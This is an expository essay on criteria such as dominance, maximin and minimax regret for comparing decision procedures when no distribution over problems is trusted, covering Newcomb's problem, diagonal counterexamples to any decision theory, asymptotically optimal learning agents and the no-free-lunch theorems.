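# Minimax regret and other worst-case criteria for choosing a decision procedure when the distribution of problems is unknown

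## Choosing a decision procedure when no distribution over problems is trusted

A decision procedure is a rule that takes a description of a decision problem and returns a choice, or probabilities of choices. "Adopt the new drug if it cured more trial patients than the old one" is a narrow example, and "choose the option with the highest expected profit" is a broad one. Statisticians and decision theorists compare such rules before anyone uses them. They usually work out how often each kind of problem will come up and prefer the rule that does best on average. This requires a probability distribution over problems, and sometimes nobody has one worth trusting. Several criteria don't need a distribution. Some check whether one rule ever does worse than another, and others compare rules by their worst performance. Most of these criteria date from mid-twentieth-century statistics, and philosophers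 now face the same difficulty when they compare theories of rational choice.

No procedure is safe on every problem, because for any procedure one can construct a diagonal problem, which uses the procedure's output to make whichever option it chooses the worse one. A criterion that avoids probabilities therefore still requires deciding which problems count, and it is an open question how much of the original difficulty returns with that decision.

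### Problems, procedures and the payoff table

A decision problem consists of the actions open to an agent, the states the world might be in, and a utility, or payoff, for each combination of action and state. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Leaving it at home when it rains carries the biggest penalty, and the penalty is smallest when the action fits the weather. An agent who knows the prior probability of rain can look at a forecast, update that probability, and take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. No decision-maker with the same information can expect to do better than an ideal agent who reasons this way, so a known prior sets an upper bound on expected performance. Without the prior there is no such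 bound, and decision procedures have to be judged by some other standard.

The comparison of procedures happens one level up. The problem class is the set of decision problems on which someone compares procedures, and the menu is the set of procedures under comparison. A payoff table has a row for each procedure on the menu and a column for each problem in the class. If a problem contains chance of its own, such as weather with a known forecast, the entry is the average over that chance. What remains uncertain is which column the agent will face. A small table with two procedures, P and Q, is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

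| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure P | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Procedure Q | 12 | 4 | 6 |

A problem distribution assigns a probability to each column, and a procedure's expected performance is the average of its payoffs weighted by those probabilities. If all columns are equally probable, Q's expected performance is 22/3, or about 7.33, and P's is 5.

Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights of the three problems. Q's lead over P is then 7w₁ − w₂ + w₃, so P wins only when w₂ is greater than 7w₁ + w₃. If problem 3 has no weight, P needs problem 2 to have a weight above 7/8. If problem 1 has no weight, P needs problem 2 to have a weight above one half. This is the lowest possible threshold, so someone who knows only that problem 2 will make up less than half of future problems can choose Q. Distrust of a distribution matters when it extends to the facts that determine the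 ranking. Here, knowing that problem 2's weight is below one half is enough to rank Q first, but above one half the ranking also depends on how the remaining weight is divided between problems 1 and 3.

### Where the weights would come from

The obvious source of a distribution over problems is a record of past ones. A hospital that has treated ten thousand patients can estimate how often each condition occurs, but someone choosing a procedure for a new kind of problem has no such record. A longer record does not always help either. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which comes from having only a sample, from identification problems, which persist however large the sample grows. In one of his examples, a doctor can either keep a patient at risk of illness under surveillance or treat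 her aggressively at once. The better policy depends on how much harm the illness does compared with the side effects of the treatment. If the data fit several answers to that question, they may not determine which policy is better.

Analysts tend to close such gaps with assumptions. This can produce what Manski calls "dueling certitudes", which are exact but contradictory predictions that follow from different assumptions. For example, one analyst comparing P and Q might give problem 2 a weight of 0.9 and problem 1 a weight of 0.1, which puts P ahead by 5 to 4.8. Another might weight all three problems equally, which puts Q ahead by a wide margin. If no available evidence favours one set of weights over the other, the precision of both averages is spurious.

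A traditional way to break the tie is to favour the simpler hypothesis, a habit that Manski traces from medieval philosophy to research on artificial intelligence. He grants that simplicity has a clear meaning when it refers to how much computation an algorithm needs, but he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. Weighting problems by simplicity gives a distribution, but one that another reasonable person may reject.

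Equal weights are less neutral than they look, because they depend on how finely one divides the problems. Suppose that problem 2 is split into nine slightly different versions, and that P earns 5 and Q earns 4 on each. The table now has eleven columns. Q earns 7 more than P on problem 1 and 1 more on problem 3, but 1 less on each of the nine versions, so the split alone puts Q behind P by 1 in total.

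All of this assumes that the choice of procedure doesn't affect which problems arise, but often it does. An insurer that starts paying every small claim without checking will soon receive more small claims, so the frequencies it recorded under its old rule are a poor guide to what it will face under the new one. *How can we compare decision theories?*, a forum post, gives a starker example, in which a being called Omega simulates the agent in one scenario and then presents the real agent with two envelopes in another. The right envelope always holds $1,000, and the left holds $1,000,000 if the simulated agent chose option B and nothing otherwise. An agent whose reasoning favors the alternative to B will find the left envelope empty, however good that reasoning is. The post concludes that one decision theory can be better than another only for certain classes of problems. That conclusion is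 fair given the example, but it leaves open who picks the class.

### Newcomb's problem and the dispute over performance

Prediction causes a second problem by making people disagree about what number belongs in the table. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick presented in 1969, according to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. In the version from *Decision Theories*, a primer for readers of the forum LessWrong, Omega can accurately predict what a person would do. It offers the person a clear box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box with either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Omega has already made its prediction, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

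| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory ranks options by what they would bring about, while evidential decision theory ranks them by what one should expect on learning that one had chosen them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theories differ in how probabilities depend on the option. In causal decision theory, this dependence is causal and not merely evidential.

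Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever way the person chooses. Under evidential decision theory, one-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the sure $1,000, or $11,000. One-boxing stays ahead as long as the accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent. A causal decision theorist instead assigns a probability q to the money already being in the box. The present choice cannot change q, so one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they use different probabilities, and the two theories already disagreed about which probabilities to use.

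In *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld argues that there is no agreed metric for judging which decision theory does better, such as causal (CDT) or evidential (EDT) decision theory, even on a single problem. He suspects that finding one would be about as hard as settling on a decision theory, because each plausible metric corresponds fairly directly to a plausible theory. If he is right, a payoff table for Newcomb's problem cannot serve as neutral evidence, because filling it in already requires favoring one of the theories.

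Evidentialists argue that people who one-box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, thinks this shows little, because for almost any pair of theories one can find cases where the first does better on average than the second. He gives a case with a sequence of choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse. His reply applies even if theories are scored by average returns, since one still has to choose the class of problems on which to compare them.

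Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, takes up the more basic question of whether faring well is a measure of rationality. He considers a Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Whether a person sees $1 million in the second box or sees that it is empty, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Yet if the predictor is reliable, people disposed to take both will seldom see the million. Two-boxers therefore do better among people who face the same boxes, while one-boxers do better among everyone who enters the room. Both comparisons are valid, but the first measures the payoff of an act and the second measures the payoff of a disposition.

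*Decision Theory Anti-realism* denies that there is any well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. On that view, the debate is more like arguing about the best programming language than about the structure of benzene. This seems too sweeping if it is meant to cover every comparison of procedures. For example, when someone who has seen the forecast decides whether to carry an umbrella, their choice neither affects the rain nor gives them evidence about it, so causal and evidential scores agree. Most problems in statistics are like this. The dispute over metrics is serious in Newcomb-like problems, where payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice.

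### What has to be settled before the table

Manski, writing about public policy, says that a comparison of policies must specify what counts as welfare, which actions are feasible, and what is known about their consequences. Comparing P and Q likewise requires specifying the menu of procedures and the class of problems, and putting the payoffs on one scale. Suppose problem 2 affects ten times as many people as its column implied, so that its true entries are 50 for P and 40 for Q. Under equal weights, P now averages 20 and Q about 19.33, so the recommendation changes from Q to P. A common scale is still necessary without probabilities, because nobody can identify a procedure's worst result unless results on different problems are comparable.

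Newcomb-like problems also require choosing how to score a procedure. One workable convention is to put an agent who runs the procedure into the problem from the start, let the predictor respond to that procedure, and record the agent's payoff. With a perfect predictor, the one-boxing procedure then scores $1,000,000 and the two-boxing procedure scores $1,000. A causal decision theorist can accept both figures and still deny that they determine what a person already facing the boxes should do.

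We must also specify whether rules are evaluated before or after the data are seen, although in ordinary statistics the timing makes no difference. Manski explains in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* that a person with a prior distribution who picks the best complete rule before seeing any data will act just as she would if she updated on the data and then chose. The proof swaps the order of averaging over states and data, which works because the choice of rule does not change the probability of seeing any particular data. In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the choice of rule does change that probability, since what the agent sees depends on what the predictor expects her to do. Planning in advance can then give different advice from choosing on the spot.

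### Wald, Savage and the three criteria

The general framework comes from the statistician Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Wald studied procedures that map the data a person might observe to the actions open to her. He proposed to judge each procedure before the data arrive, by its average loss over repeated samples. By Manski's account the method has three steps: list the states of the world that one considers possible, discard every procedure that another one beats or matches in all of them, and apply some further criterion to the rest. The states correspond to the problems in the table for P and Q, so Wald's first step already includes the choice of problem class. For the last step Wald concentrated on two options, averaging over a subjective distribution and minimizing the greatest loss. He thought the second reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist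 or the experimenter does not know it. Leonard Savage, reviewing the work in 1951, called the second option "ultra-pessimistic" and proposed a criterion based on regret instead.

Three criteria came out of this exchange. One procedure *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every problem in the class and better on at least one. The criterion of dominance keeps only the admissible procedures, which are those that no other available procedure dominates. *Maximin*, which is Wald's rule restated for payoffs instead of losses, picks the procedure whose lowest payoff on any problem in the class, called its security level, is highest. *Minimax regret* picks the procedure whose largest regret is smallest. A procedure's regret on a problem is a benchmark's payoff on that problem minus the procedure's own. Manski thinks there are reasonable ways to choose among admissible procedures but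 no optimal way.

Savage himself soon offered a reason to think that nobody needs the last two. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out axioms for preference which imply that a person maximizes expected utility under some subjective distribution, and he held that being rational means obeying them. Anyone who obeys them has a distribution over problems, whether or not she could defend it to a colleague who has a different one. Maurice Allais had questioned axioms of this kind in 1953, and Daniel Ellsberg did so in 1961, both as a description of how people choose and as a standard for how they should.

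## How to build a problem on which a given procedure loses

If one procedure did at least as well as every rival on every problem, we would not need to find a distribution over problems. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to build a diagonal problem against any candidate procedure.

### Skalse's two boxes

Suppose someone proposes a decision theory, XDT, and claims that its followers do at least as well as anyone else on every fair problem. A fair problem is, roughly, one where the payoff depends on what an agent chooses, not on how it arrives at the choice. Skalse builds a problem from XDT itself, which he calls DP(XDT). The agent may take either a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The organizer first works out whether XDT permits taking the opaque box in this problem. If it does, the organizer leaves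 the opaque box empty, and otherwise puts $2,000 in it. The agent knows this rule.

Skalse assumes that an acceptable theory always permits at least one option. This rules out some theories, such as the kind that permits an option only if it still looks best once the agent has settled on it, since some problems have no such option. Three cases remain, and in each of them a rival theory, YDT, does better:

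| What XDT permits | Opaque box holds | XDT follower gets | YDT recommends | YDT follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | $0 | Transparent box | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $1,000 or $0 | Transparent box | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, YDT reverses XDT's advice and gains $1,000 by doing so. In the last row, XDT permits its followers to choose either box or to randomize. A follower who takes the opaque box with probability p gets $1,000 × (1 − p) on average, while the YDT follower gets $1,000 for certain. If XDT permits always taking the transparent box, a follower who does so ties with YDT, but only because of her own habit, since XDT also permits the choice that leaves her with nothing.

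XDT's defenders could write that habit into the theory by adding the instruction "in DP(XDT), take the transparent box", but the amended theory is a new theory, and the recipe yields a new problem from it. (In discussing this patch, Skalse puts $2,000 in the opaque box even though XDT permits taking that box. This contradicts his own rule, but correcting it doesn't affect the argument.) Making a theory's advice depend on the agent's prior probabilities doesn't help either, because the organizer then fills the box according to what the theory permits for an agent with that prior.

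To set up the problem, the organizer needs a description of it and a way to compute XDT's output, which must exist if anyone is to use XDT, but no information about the person who will choose. The contents of the boxes are then fixed, and anyone who takes a given box gets what is in it. An XDT follower who departed from XDT by mistake and took the box with the better prize would get that prize, as anyone else would. This differs from a problem that fines people for believing XDT.

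Newcomb's problem is also different, because the money there depends on a prediction about the individual. Defenders of causal decision theory can say that two-boxers end up poorer only because the predictor gave them worse options. They can't say that here, since XDT and YDT followers find the same boxes with the same contents.

### What the replies cost

The simplest reply is to call the problem unfair and drop it from the problem class. Skalse asks what principle would exclude it. The obvious principles require that a problem be winnable and that its payoff depend only on the act. This problem meets both requirements, since anyone can take the better box and the payoff depends only on which box they take. A suitable principle would have to object to something else, such as how the contents depend on a theory's output, without also excluding problems we want to keep.

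A subtler reply is that the two agents face different problems, even though the boxes are the same. If each knows which theory she follows, then for an XDT follower, taking the opaque box would be evidence that XDT permits it, and hence that the box is empty. A YDT follower has no reason to draw that inference. Skalse distinguishes situations that are physically equivalent (the same states, actions and payoffs), experientially equivalent (the same observations) and epistemically equivalent (the same probability for every proposition). The two agents' situations are physically and experientially equivalent, but not epistemically equivalent. If a comparison of theories requires epistemic equivalence, then XDT has not lost to YDT on the same problem.

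This would also disqualify many comparisons on Newcomb's problem. Skalse notes that a causal and an evidential decision theorist who know their own theories can predict their own choices, and from those infer different contents for the opaque box. Taken literally, the requirement would even rule out comparing two people who know that they will decide differently about an umbrella. They already assign different probabilities to "I will take the umbrella", so they would never face the same problem and we could not compare them in a payoff table. Anyone who gives this reply has to say which beliefs must match and which may differ.

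One can also accept that XDT's follower gets less but deny that she made a mistake. XDT's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and nothing if it recommends the opaque one, so the transparent box looks like the right recommendation, even though somebody else leaves with $2,000. We often excuse a worse result this way, for example when someone declines a lottery ticket that turns out to win. But that person didn't know the winning number, whereas the agent in DP(XDT) has information that logically entails what is in the box. It is also hard to maintain that the YDT follower was wrong to take $2,000. If both agents chose correctly, the right choice depends on which theory the chooser follows, and Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

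I still expect this reply to appeal to anyone who evaluates procedures as complete rules. No theory can collect $2,000 in the problem built from it, so XDT could get at most $1,000 there, whatever it recommended. Only rules that the organizer did not consult get the extra $1,000. Whether XDT "loses" therefore depends on whether its result is compared with the best XDT could get or the best anyone could get.

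### An offer that depends on the agent's own program

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a still simpler problem, the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent chooses between a₀, which pays 1/2 for certain, and a₁, which pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this problem and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the payoffs by $2,000 gives the two boxes again, with a sure $1,000 and an alternative worth $2,000 only if the procedure does not choose it.

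DP(XDT) refers to a fixed theory, XDT, so agents that follow another theory can collect the larger prize. The Simplified Adversarial Offer instead refers to the program of whichever agent is choosing, so no deterministic agent ever gets 1. An agent that chooses a₀ gets 1/2, and one that chooses a₁ gets 0. A second agent could get 1 only if the offer still referred to the first agent's program.

Oesterheld and colleagues use the offer to show that standard Bayesian decision theory can contradict itself. The theory assumes logical omniscience, so the agent knows every logical and mathematical fact relevant to its decision, including what its own program will output. Suppose the agent is deterministic and always takes the option it knows to be worth more. If it knows that it will choose a₀, then it knows that a₁ is worth 1, so it chooses a₁. If it knows that it will choose a₁, then it knows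 that a₁ is worth 0, so it chooses a₀. In both cases it does something other than what it knew it would do, which is impossible, so no such agent can exist.

The same contradiction arises with the two boxes if XDT is the rule "take whichever box you know to hold more". If the rule permits only the transparent box, the opaque box is full and the rule should recommend it instead. If the rule permits the opaque box, that box is empty. To avoid the contradiction, we must drop at least one of the assumptions that the agent is deterministic, that it knows its own output, and that it always takes the better option. Oesterheld and colleagues give up logical omniscience and study agents that learn from repeated decisions. These agents come to take the sure 1/2 almost every time.

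They call the offer extreme and unrealistic, but point out that ordinary strategic interactions have the same ingredients. A penalty taker in football wants to shoot wherever the goalkeeper doesn't dive, and the goalkeeper wants to dive wherever the shot goes. If each could deduce the other's choice, at least one of them would have a reason to change their own.

Randomizing does not protect an agent from a predictor who knows the probabilities. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, describes n closed boxes, of which the agent may take one. The predictor puts the prize in a box that the agent assigns a probability of at most 1/n to taking. Such a box exists because the n probabilities add up to one. An agent that knows the rule must assign a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to missing the prize, which is at least 90 percent with ten boxes. Hoang's predictor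 uses the agent's beliefs about its own choice, so this construction is easier to call unfair than DP(XDT). Hoang notes that the result does not apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized learning agent, because its framework does not let rewards depend on how uncertain the agent is about its own decision.

### Agents that learn from their losses

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, study agents that act forever. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Their problem class contains every environment that is deterministic and computable, meaning that some program can calculate its response to any history of actions. A policy specifies the agent's action after each history, and its value at a given time is an average of the rewards still to come, weighted by a discount function.

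Let G(t) be the gap at time t between the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point on and the value of the agent's own policy. There are two standards:

- A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if G(t) approaches zero in every environment in the class.
- A policy is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of G(1), G(2), …, G(n) approaches zero as n grows, again in every environment in the class.

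A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

No computable policy meets even the weak standard, and the proof is a diagonal construction. Let the agent have two actions, up and down, and let π be any computable policy. Define an environment that gives reward 1 if the action differs from the one π would take after the same history, and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable because π is, so it belongs to the class. An agent that always did the opposite of π would get 1 at every step, while π gets 0, so the gap is always 1 and averaging can't reduce it. Learning doesn't help because the environment depends on all of π, including how π responds to its losses.

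This proof does not work against an uncomputable policy, since the environment built from that policy might also be uncomputable and so outside the class. Lattimore and Hutter need another argument to show that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is strongly optimal when the discount function is computable. In their first environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop playing long runs of down, because each one would pull its value below 1/2 by a fixed amount. Let T be a time after which it never plays such a run. The second environment is identical until T, after which a long enough run of down unlocks a reward of 1 for every further play of down.

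The policy never finds the reward, because it behaves just as it did in the first environment. Its value is at most 1/2, while always playing down has value at least 3/4, so the gap is always at least 1/4. The second environment depends on the policy only through the number T, so it is computable even if the policy isn't.

Some uncomputable policies are weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter construct one for geometric discounting, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction of the step before. The agent lists all the environments in the class and acts as though it were in the first one that fits its history. It occasionally explores at random, in bursts that become longer and rarer. But under another discount function, no policy is weakly optimal. The agent's planning horizon then grows in proportion to its age, and finding a hidden reward at time t may take about t exploratory steps in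 a row. An agent that repeatedly explores for that long loses too much reward to be weakly optimal.

Lattimore and Hutter offer some reassurance to someone choosing a learning procedure. They argue that the environment that defeats a policy is a single one, about as complex as the policy itself, and that the world does not generally seem to be adversarial. They grant that this is less reassuring when the environment is itself a learning agent, because the two could then become more and more complex in response to each other. A smaller problem class also helps, because their own method would run on a computer with a source of random numbers if the class contained only environments with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

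### The dangers of endless exploration

The argument against strong optimality depends on the agent eventually stopping its long experiments. A randomizing agent need never stop, because it can explore with probability 1/t at step t, which makes exploration increasingly rare but never ends it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use this to construct Inq, an agent that is strongly optimal with probability 1 in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. Inq considers exploratory plans of every length and is more likely to follow a plan the more information it expects to gain from it. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so the total probability of exploring falls towards zero.

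The result assumes that Inq's prior gives the true environment a positive probability, which for the full class means that the environment is computable. It also assumes a bounded horizon, so that the agent doesn't become ever more far-sighted. Inq itself is uncomputable. According to Cohen and colleagues, a simple change to the 2011 argument shows that no computable policy, even a randomized one, can be strongly optimal over this class, so the diagonal construction still gives a problem on which any procedure that someone could actually run loses.

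Strong optimality is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because G(t) compares the agent with the best policy from its present position. If an agent destroys itself on the first step and then receives 0 forever, whatever it does, no policy could do better from there, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as asymptotically optimal.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter show in a later paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), that this outcome is hard to avoid. They assume that in the true environment no course of action leads to near-maximal rewards forever. They then prove that, for a strongly optimal agent, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to bring it about with more than some fixed probability.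 If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second condition being "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power to reach it.

Any untried course of action might lead to higher rewards in some computable environment that fits everything the agent has seen, so an agent whose guarantee covers all those environments has to keep trying such actions. If each attempt carries an independent 1 percent chance of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 percent. The assumption about rewards excludes the case where an agent already receives almost the maximum and could stop exploring because it has nothing better to look for. Cohen and colleagues add that the results apply to all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time even without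 this assumption.

Much research on learning agents avoids the difficulty by assuming that every state can be reached from every other, so that any mistake can be undone. The 2020 paper instead proposes a lower benchmark. Its agent, Mentee, leaves the exploring to a mentor and performs at least as well as the mentor in the long run. Accepting the lower benchmark seems sensible where some mistakes are fatal, but if the mentor performs poorly, the guarantee allows Mentee to perform poorly too.

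### Equal averages and unequal shortfalls

The no-free-lunch theorems are about average performance, though people often cite them to show that every procedure loses somewhere. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) consider a finite set of points and a finite list of possible values. A problem assigns one of these values to each point. A search algorithm looks up the value of one new point at a time and uses what it has seen to choose the next. If all possible problems have equal weight, any two algorithms that have looked up the same number of points perform equally well on average, by any measure that depends only on the values they found.

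To see why, suppose there are three points, each with a cost of 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems. Whichever point an algorithm looks up first, that point has cost 0 in four of the problems, and whichever point it looks up next has cost 0 in two of those four. The costs it has seen carry no information about the rest, so no way of using them is better than another. The theorem also holds for randomized algorithms.

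Nobody builds these cost functions from an algorithm's output, so the theorem doesn't rely on diagonal problems. The diagonal construction, for its part, does not imply equal averages. Let procedure T always take the transparent box and procedure O always take the opaque one, and build a two-box problem from each:

| | Problem built from T | Problem built from O |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure T | $1,000 | $1,000 |
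| Procedure O | $2,000 | $0 |

Each procedure loses on the problem built from it, and both average $1,000 when the two problems are weighted equally. The tie depends on the amounts. If the larger prize were $3,000, each procedure would still lose on the problem built from it, but O would average $1,500 and T $1,000.

The no-free-lunch result also depends on which problems are in the class. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, shows that all algorithms have the same average performance on a finite set of equally likely cost functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that reshuffling the costs among the points always gives another function in the set. A class in which neighbouring points have similar costs is usually not closed under permutation, because reshuffling destroys the similarity. Igel and Toussaint think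 the classes people care about in practice are unlikely to be closed in this way. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some algorithms do better than others on average if simpler classification problems get more weight, but this is of little use to anyone who shares Manski's doubts about simplicity.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the uniform distribution over problems as a tool for proofs and denies that the theorems are a reason to assume it. He compares cross-validation, which chooses the algorithm that did best on data held back for testing, with "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one that did worst. Over the set of all objective functions, each method beats the other equally often. I take this as a reason to state one's assumptions about the problem class.

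Even when two algorithms have the same average, one may be able to lose to the other by more. Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head minimax distinction: one algorithm beats the other by a certain margin on some problem, but never loses to it by that margin. They give an example with three points (left, middle and right) and possible costs of 1, 2 and 3. Each algorithm looks up two points:

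- Algorithm L starts on the left. If it sees 1 or 2 it goes to the middle, and if it sees 3 it goes to the right.
- Algorithm M starts in the middle. If it sees 1 it goes to the left, and if it sees 2 it goes to the right.

An algorithm scores 2 if it finds the costs 2 and 3, 0 if it finds 1 and 2, and 1 if it finds anything else. When the costs from left to right are 1, 2 and 3, L finds 1 and 2 and scores 0, while M finds 2 and 3 and scores 2. Wolpert and Macready prove that L does not beat M by 2 on any assignment of costs.

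The example doesn't specify what M does after seeing a 3. If M then goes left, checking all 27 problems by hand shows that the algorithms tie on 18, L wins by 1 on five, and M wins by 1 on three and by 2 on one. Both average 1, as the theorem requires, and both have a lowest score of 0, so neither the uniform average nor maximin can separate them. But L's largest shortfall against M is 2, while M's against L is only 1, so a criterion based on the largest shortfall would choose M.

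The scoring rule in this example is contrived, and Wolpert and Macready did not know how common such asymmetries are or which measures of performance produce them. They proved that the asymmetry disappears if the two algorithms never look up any of the same points. They reported that very little was known about randomized algorithms, which can always overlap because they may look up any point.

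## Dominance within a restricted class of problems

The diagonal construction rules out a procedure that does at least as well as every rival on every problem. One procedure may still do at least as well as a particular rival on every problem, and the construction may fail if the class excludes the problems it relies on. Both possibilities matter to someone without a trusted distribution, because if one procedure dominates another, no distribution favours the dominated one.

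### What dominance requires

The definition of dominance given earlier allows two procedures to tie on some problems. Decision theorists often call this weak dominance, and speak of strict dominance when one procedure does better on every problem. Adding a procedure R to the earlier table gives an example of each:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure P | 5 | 5 | 5 |
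| Procedure Q | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Procedure R | 4 | 4 | 4 |

P strictly dominates R, while Q dominates R only weakly, because they tie on problem 2. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, P's expected lead over R is w₁ + w₂ + w₃, which is always 1. Q's expected lead over R is 8w₁ + 2w₃, which is never negative and is zero only if problem 2 has all the weight. We can therefore discard R without knowing the weights. If two procedures each beat the other on some problem, however, their ranking depends on the distribution, because each ranks higher when all the weight is on a problem where it wins.

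Dominance also avoids two difficulties raised earlier. Splitting problem 2 into nine versions changes an equally weighted average, but P still beats R on every version. Multiplying a column by ten doesn't affect dominance either, since dominance depends only on comparisons of payoffs within a column.

Causal decision theorists also use a dominance argument, but theirs compares acts rather than procedures. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason identically. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so it strictly dominates cooperating. Yet when both twins run the same procedure, each gets only $1,000 if that procedure chooses the dominant act, compared with $1,000,000 if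 it cooperates.

### Why dominance seldom decides

Neither P nor Q dominates the other, so dominance can't settle the choice between them after R is discarded. Dominance may also eliminate no procedures at all. If every procedure is the sole best on some problem in the class, then every procedure is admissible, because a procedure that dominated X would have to do at least as well as X on the problem where X is best, and none does.

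Dominance can easily fail to eliminate any procedure when the class of problems is large. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in most situations, but a predictor could reward agents who follow it and punish everyone else. If the class contains a similar predictor for each procedure under consideration, dominance eliminates none of them, including the alphabetical rule. In some statistical problems, every rule is admissible even without a predictor.

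A procedure can also be admissible without being best on any problem. One that scores 8, 4.5 and 5.5 on the three problems does worse than Q on problems 1 and 3 and worse than P on problem 2, but neither P nor Q dominates it. Tossing a fair coin between P and Q averages 8.5, 4.5 and 5.5, so the coin toss dominates this procedure if it is also an option. Admissibility therefore depends on which procedures are available as well as on the class of problems.

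The diagonal construction does not show that any procedure is inadmissible, because the procedure that beats X on one problem may do worse than X on another, as with procedures T and O and their two boxes.

In a forum post, DiGiovanni and Clifton, who work on AI safety, object more broadly to choosing norms of rationality by asking which ones "win". According to several well-known arguments for Bayesian decision theory, people who violate its norms are disposed to choose a plan that is certainly worse for them than another available plan. DiGiovanni and Clifton reply that these arguments show only that an agent who avoids such plans behaves as if she had some prior distribution and utility function. The arguments don't establish which prior she should have, or even that she should write one down, and the prior that fits her choices afterwards may have nothing to do with what she believes.

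The choice between P and Q illustrates this. Each ranks first under one of the two sets of weights the analysts disagreed about earlier, so either choice is consistent with some prior. Someone could also have reached either choice by a different method.

One such route is to use imprecise probabilities, which represent uncertainty by a set of distributions instead of one. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which identifies the plans that are permissible under those probabilities and still protects the agent from sure losses. The agent may then choose among the permissible plans by minimax regret, by maximin applied to expected utility, or by a moral constraint. The need to avoid dominated plans is therefore not a reason to prefer this method to maximizing expected utility under a precise prior, or the reverse.

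They find other senses of "winning" no more helpful. Guarantees about long-run performance assume repeated attempts, but some decisions about advanced AI may be irreversible. A good track record matters only if whatever made the method work before still holds, and judging whether it does requires beliefs that don't come from the record alone. They conclude that people also need principles that don't rest on performance, such as Occam's razor or the principle of indifference, and they favour suspending judgment where such principles don't settle a question.

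A reader replied that Occam's razor may be more about which plausible hypothesis would be easiest to disprove next than about which to believe. This is a sensible way to plan research, but it gives no weights to someone who must choose between P and Q today, so it doesn't answer the complaint about dominance. DiGiovanni and Clifton themselves raise a more serious qualification. On a view called time-slice rationality, a person today and the same person tomorrow are different decision-makers, and neither need be irrational if their choices together produce a sure loss. That would weaken dominance arguments about sequences of choices, but not the case against adopting R as a complete procedure.

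### Shrinking the class

If we remove problem 2 from the class, Q strictly dominates both P and R, and no weights are necessary. If we instead remove problems 1 and 3, P strictly dominates Q and R. Any procedure that is uniquely best on some problem dominates the others when the class contains only that problem. A restriction therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on which procedure it helps.

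Such a reason may come from how the procedure will be used. A navigation program for ships, for example, need not handle mountain roads. Philosophers comparing general theories of choice cannot appeal to a limited use, and have instead tried to exclude some problems as unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no decision theory outperforms all others in every setting. They propose functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the output of her decision function that would have the best results. They think it is superior to causal and evidential decision theory whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They call these problems fair, but admit that fairness still needs a satisfactory formal definition.

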